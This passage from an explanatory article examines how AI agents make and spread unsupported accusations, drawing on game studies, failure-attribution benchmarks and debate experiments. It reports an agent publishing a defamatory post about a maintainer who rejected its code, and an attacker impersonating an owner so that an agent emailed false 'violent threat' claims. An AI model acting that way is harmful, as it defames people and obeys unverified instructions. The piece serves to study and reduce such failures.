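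To judge a remedy fairly, researchers would therefore need to count the correct accusations it prevents as well as the unsupported ones. For example, they could run the six-player game by Yuan and colleagues from the same starting conditions with and without a staged debate, then compare both counts and the votes. They should report the counts separately for crew and impostors, since the validator and the training on wins affected the two sides differently.

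Complete silence could look like a success if correct accusations were not counted. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crew members together, some crews learned to say nothing in meetings and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. At first they won nearly every game without making any accusations, but an impostor who knew the trick could have beaten it by keeping quiet too. The researchers prevented this by leaving one crew member out of the training, so the others could not rely on everyone staying silent.

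## Do the findings hold for agents that work together outside games?

Suppose a company has one agent collect sales figures, another calculate the totals and a third write a report. The report is wrong, and when a manager asks why, the writing agent blames the calculating agent. But the writing agent has seen only the totals, so it can't tell whether the error began in the calculation or in the sales figures. If the manager believes the accusation, the company may replace a working agent and keep the faulty one.

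An agent could also name a culprit without evidence, and others could act on the accusation before anyone checks it, when agents monitor one another for misuse or negotiate for rival owners. In a negotiation, one agent might claim that the other side is hiding a defect. Agents already make and act on unsupported accusations in games, where even a werewolf's accusation usually shifts listeners' beliefs. How often they do so at work depends partly on how work differs from a game.

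### What changes outside a game

The rules of a hidden-role game permit deception, and impostors need it to win. Agents that share a task usually gain nothing by blaming a colleague, so they should make fewer accusations in bad faith. Having nothing to gain would not stop an agent like Dev, who accused Elif sincerely. Listeners may also be less careful when nobody has told them to expect a liar. Agents with rival owners again have a motive to deceive, because a seller's agent may profit if the buyer distrusts a competitor.

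A hidden-role game always has a guilty player, but a task at work may fail because a website was down or the instructions were unclear. Ruling out other suspects therefore proves much less at work, which should raise the share of accusations that are unsupported. If Anna clears three of her four suspects in a game with one impostor, the fourth must be guilty. Now suppose four agents worked on a failed task, with a 50% chance that none of them was at fault and a 12.5% chance for each of being the only culprit. After Anna clears three, the probability that the fourth was at fault is only 20% (0.125/0.625).

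Meetings in these games also end in a vote, which pressures players to name somebody. Most work has no such deadline, so agents will probably make fewer baseless accusations there. But the pressure is just as strong if a manager asks which agent caused a failure and expects a name.

Accusations are unusually frequent in games. Yang and colleagues warn that this may make models look more credulous in Werewolf than they would be elsewhere. They expect accusations in negotiations to be rarer but to carry higher stakes. There would then be fewer baseless accusations in total, but the share that are baseless could still be as high as in a game.

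Some of these differences would raise the rates in the workplace and others would lower them, so neither the 53.5% nor the 11.5% from the games by Yuan and colleagues can be used as an estimate for the workplace.

### Blaming an agent for a failed task

The closest evidence comes from research on failure attribution, the task of working out which agent caused a failure and at what step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had language models read them (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). Their best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

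Those logs recorded what each agent produced but not what it had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the judging model both the inputs and the outputs from 220 failed runs of three systems that answered questions or fixed software. With these and a description of the system, the judge named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%.

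Even with the full record, the judge named the right agent but the wrong step in at least 36% of runs, which is more than half of the runs in which it named the right agent. Some of these answers may resemble a lucky accusation in a game, where the accused player is guilty but the stated reason is wrong. Others may have been reasonable, since the decisive step is often debatable, and even the expert annotators agreed less about steps than about agents.

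These scores measure accuracy, not whether the judge had evidence. They also reward guessing, because every run had a labelled culprit and a judge that declined to name one could only lose points.

A high score can also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent. Each run had 30 steps, and researchers had inserted an error into one of them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs, far more often than a random guess would. But a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found it every time, because the inserted errors had left recognisable traces in the wording.

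The agent's written reasoning also stopped after the error in almost every run. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the correct answers, and both then scored almost 100%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, a superficial cue much like Elif's silence.

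Some scoring methods reward blaming every agent. Another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited contains 600 conversations, each with one or more faulty agents. A program that labelled every agent as faulty scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer counted only if it named exactly the right agents, the program scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

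Models may be better at attributing failures than the scores suggest, because a failure can have several reasonable explanations. If one agent invents a fact and the agent responsible for checking it misses the error, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, but someone else might blame the agent that invented the fact. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the poor results in earlier work largely stem from restrictive benchmarks, and that modern models give answers similar to those of human experts when a benchmark allows for several perspectives. A mismatch with a benchmark's answer is therefore not always a mistake, though a model can still be guessing when it gives an answer that some expert shares.

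In all of these studies, the judge is an outsider reading a log. An agent that worked on the task might know more about what happened, but it might also have a reason to protect itself. There appear to be no comparable figures for agents that blame one another during a task or negotiate for rival owners.

### One misinformed agent in a group

Studies of multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question before settling on an answer, show how a sincere but mistaken agent can affect a group. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three members of a group a false passage relevant to the question, without instructing any of them to deceive. The researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies of the model that received the same passages but did not talk to each other.

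When one agent was misinformed, debating was never significantly better than voting. On questions of moral judgement, debate followed by a vote was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than voting alone. The two uninformed agents could have outvoted the misinformed one, but debating gave it a chance to persuade them.

When agents disagreed, an uninformed agent was no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than an uninformed peer's. But the misinformed agent disagreed with the others much more often, so it had more chances to change their minds. Its answer also prevailed more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

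Talking can also improve accuracy. Debate was up to 24 points more accurate than voting when two or all three agents had read the false passage, though not for every model and task. An organisation that banned discussion to stop baseless claims from spreading would lose this benefit.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could make groups of models less accurate over time, even when the more capable models were in the majority. Models often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning.

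These experiments concern answers to questions, not accusations, and Becker and colleagues tested only open-weight models. They are still relevant to blame at work because the misinformed agent, much like Dev, is sincere but wrong and has well-meaning colleagues.

### Agents that accused people

In February 2026, a deployed agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* describes a blog post in which the agent accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and made claims that he disputed. The agent later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

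The agent did have some evidence, since it knew that Shambaugh had closed its request. The accusation would count as supported under a rule that required only that the accuser had dealt with the target. But the rejection alone could not show that he was prejudiced, because a maintainer can turn down code for many reasons.

The agent's instructions may have contributed. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the file that defined the agent's personality. The file included instructions to have strong opinions, stop hedging and not "stand down" when right. The anonymous person who ran the agent denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

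Nobody can confirm that account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post or prompted it by hand. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that people overhype and misrepresent such agents, and that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly came from humans.

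Researchers have produced a more extreme accusation in a deliberate test. *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies of agents under attack and lists "agent-to-agent libelous sharing" among the results. BestHub's summary of the study, *What 11 Critical Security Flaws Were Uncovered in OpenClaw AI Agents?*, describes an attacker who impersonated an agent's owner, invented an emergency and instructed the agent to tell others about it. The agent had no evidence beyond the attacker's word and had not established the attacker's identity, but it emailed its whole mailing list, falsely calling a researcher an "active violent threat".

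The evidence from outside games is therefore limited. These two cases show that agents can spread serious accusations without good grounds, but not how often they do so.

### Recording where a claim came from

Agents could attach a source to every claim, stating whether they saw it, heard it from another agent or inferred it. In the sales example, the writing agent would have to report that it saw a wrong total and inferred that the calculating agent was to blame. The manager could then ask what the inference was based on. Yuan and colleagues sort accusations in a similar way, but only after the game and without a category for inference.

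An agent can label a claim wrongly, so the software that passes messages should record the sender and the original document where possible. These labels matter because they can change how much weight a model gives a claim. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) presented the same text to three small open models either as another agent's answer or as their own earlier one. All three gave it much more weight when it was presented as their own. They also gave more weight to a source's stated track record than to its status, and less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a source with no description. Agents that work together for months could build up such a record, unlike players in a short game.

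Becker and colleagues added a general one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when the group decided by vote, with no significant loss when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers. Agents should therefore give sources when they first make their claims, rather than leave them to a check at the end.

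Anyone weighing the claims should also count a repeated claim only once. Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model debate for twelve rounds and measured how often they were right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, their final agreement was worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent opinions, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered the same questions without seeing one another's answers. If three agents blame the calculating agent after a long discussion, a manager should treat their agreement as little more than one opinion unless the agents can point to separate evidence.

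### Allowing "no suspect" as an answer

An agent investigating a failure should be able to say that it doesn't know who was responsible, or that nobody was. Some systems already allow this. *VerifyMAS* (2026) has a model check a proposed explanation of a failure and answer "neutral" if the evidence is weak, mixed or incomplete. In *AECG* (2026), the judge decides whether a stored set of instructions contributed to a failure, and its prompt recommends "conservative abstention over unsupported negative evidence".

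Allowing agents to name no suspect may not be enough, since the Geese rarely used their option to skip a vote. Developers would also have to stop treating "no suspect" as a wrong answer when they test or train agents. They could include failed tasks in which no agent was at fault, and penalise a false accusation more heavily than an admission of ignorance.

### Keeping logs, even incomplete ones

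Most workplaces probably have nothing like a game's engine log. Agents may use outside services that keep no accessible records, talk to people by phone or work for companies that won't share their data. Privacy rules may require a company to delete some records. Without a complete log, nobody can check every accusation as Yuan and colleagues do.

But a partial log can still settle some claims. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from the earlier benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues and found that developers could not reliably assign blame from the agents' outputs alone in at least 21% of cases. The outputs might have been enough in the remaining cases, which make up at most 79%. In the sales example, a saved copy of the original figures would show whether the error was there before the calculating agent began, even without a record of how that agent worked.

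In the matplotlib case, public activity on GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, shows that the code request, the attack and the apology all fell within a single 59-hour stretch. But Shambaugh has no record of the messages between the agent and its operator, so he cannot establish who decided to publish the post.

Incomplete logs can also mislead an investigator. If one agent records everything and another records almost nothing, the first agent's mistakes are much easier to find, and the investigator may blame it for a failure the second caused. Investigators should treat missing records as a gap in the evidence, not as a sign of innocence or guilt.
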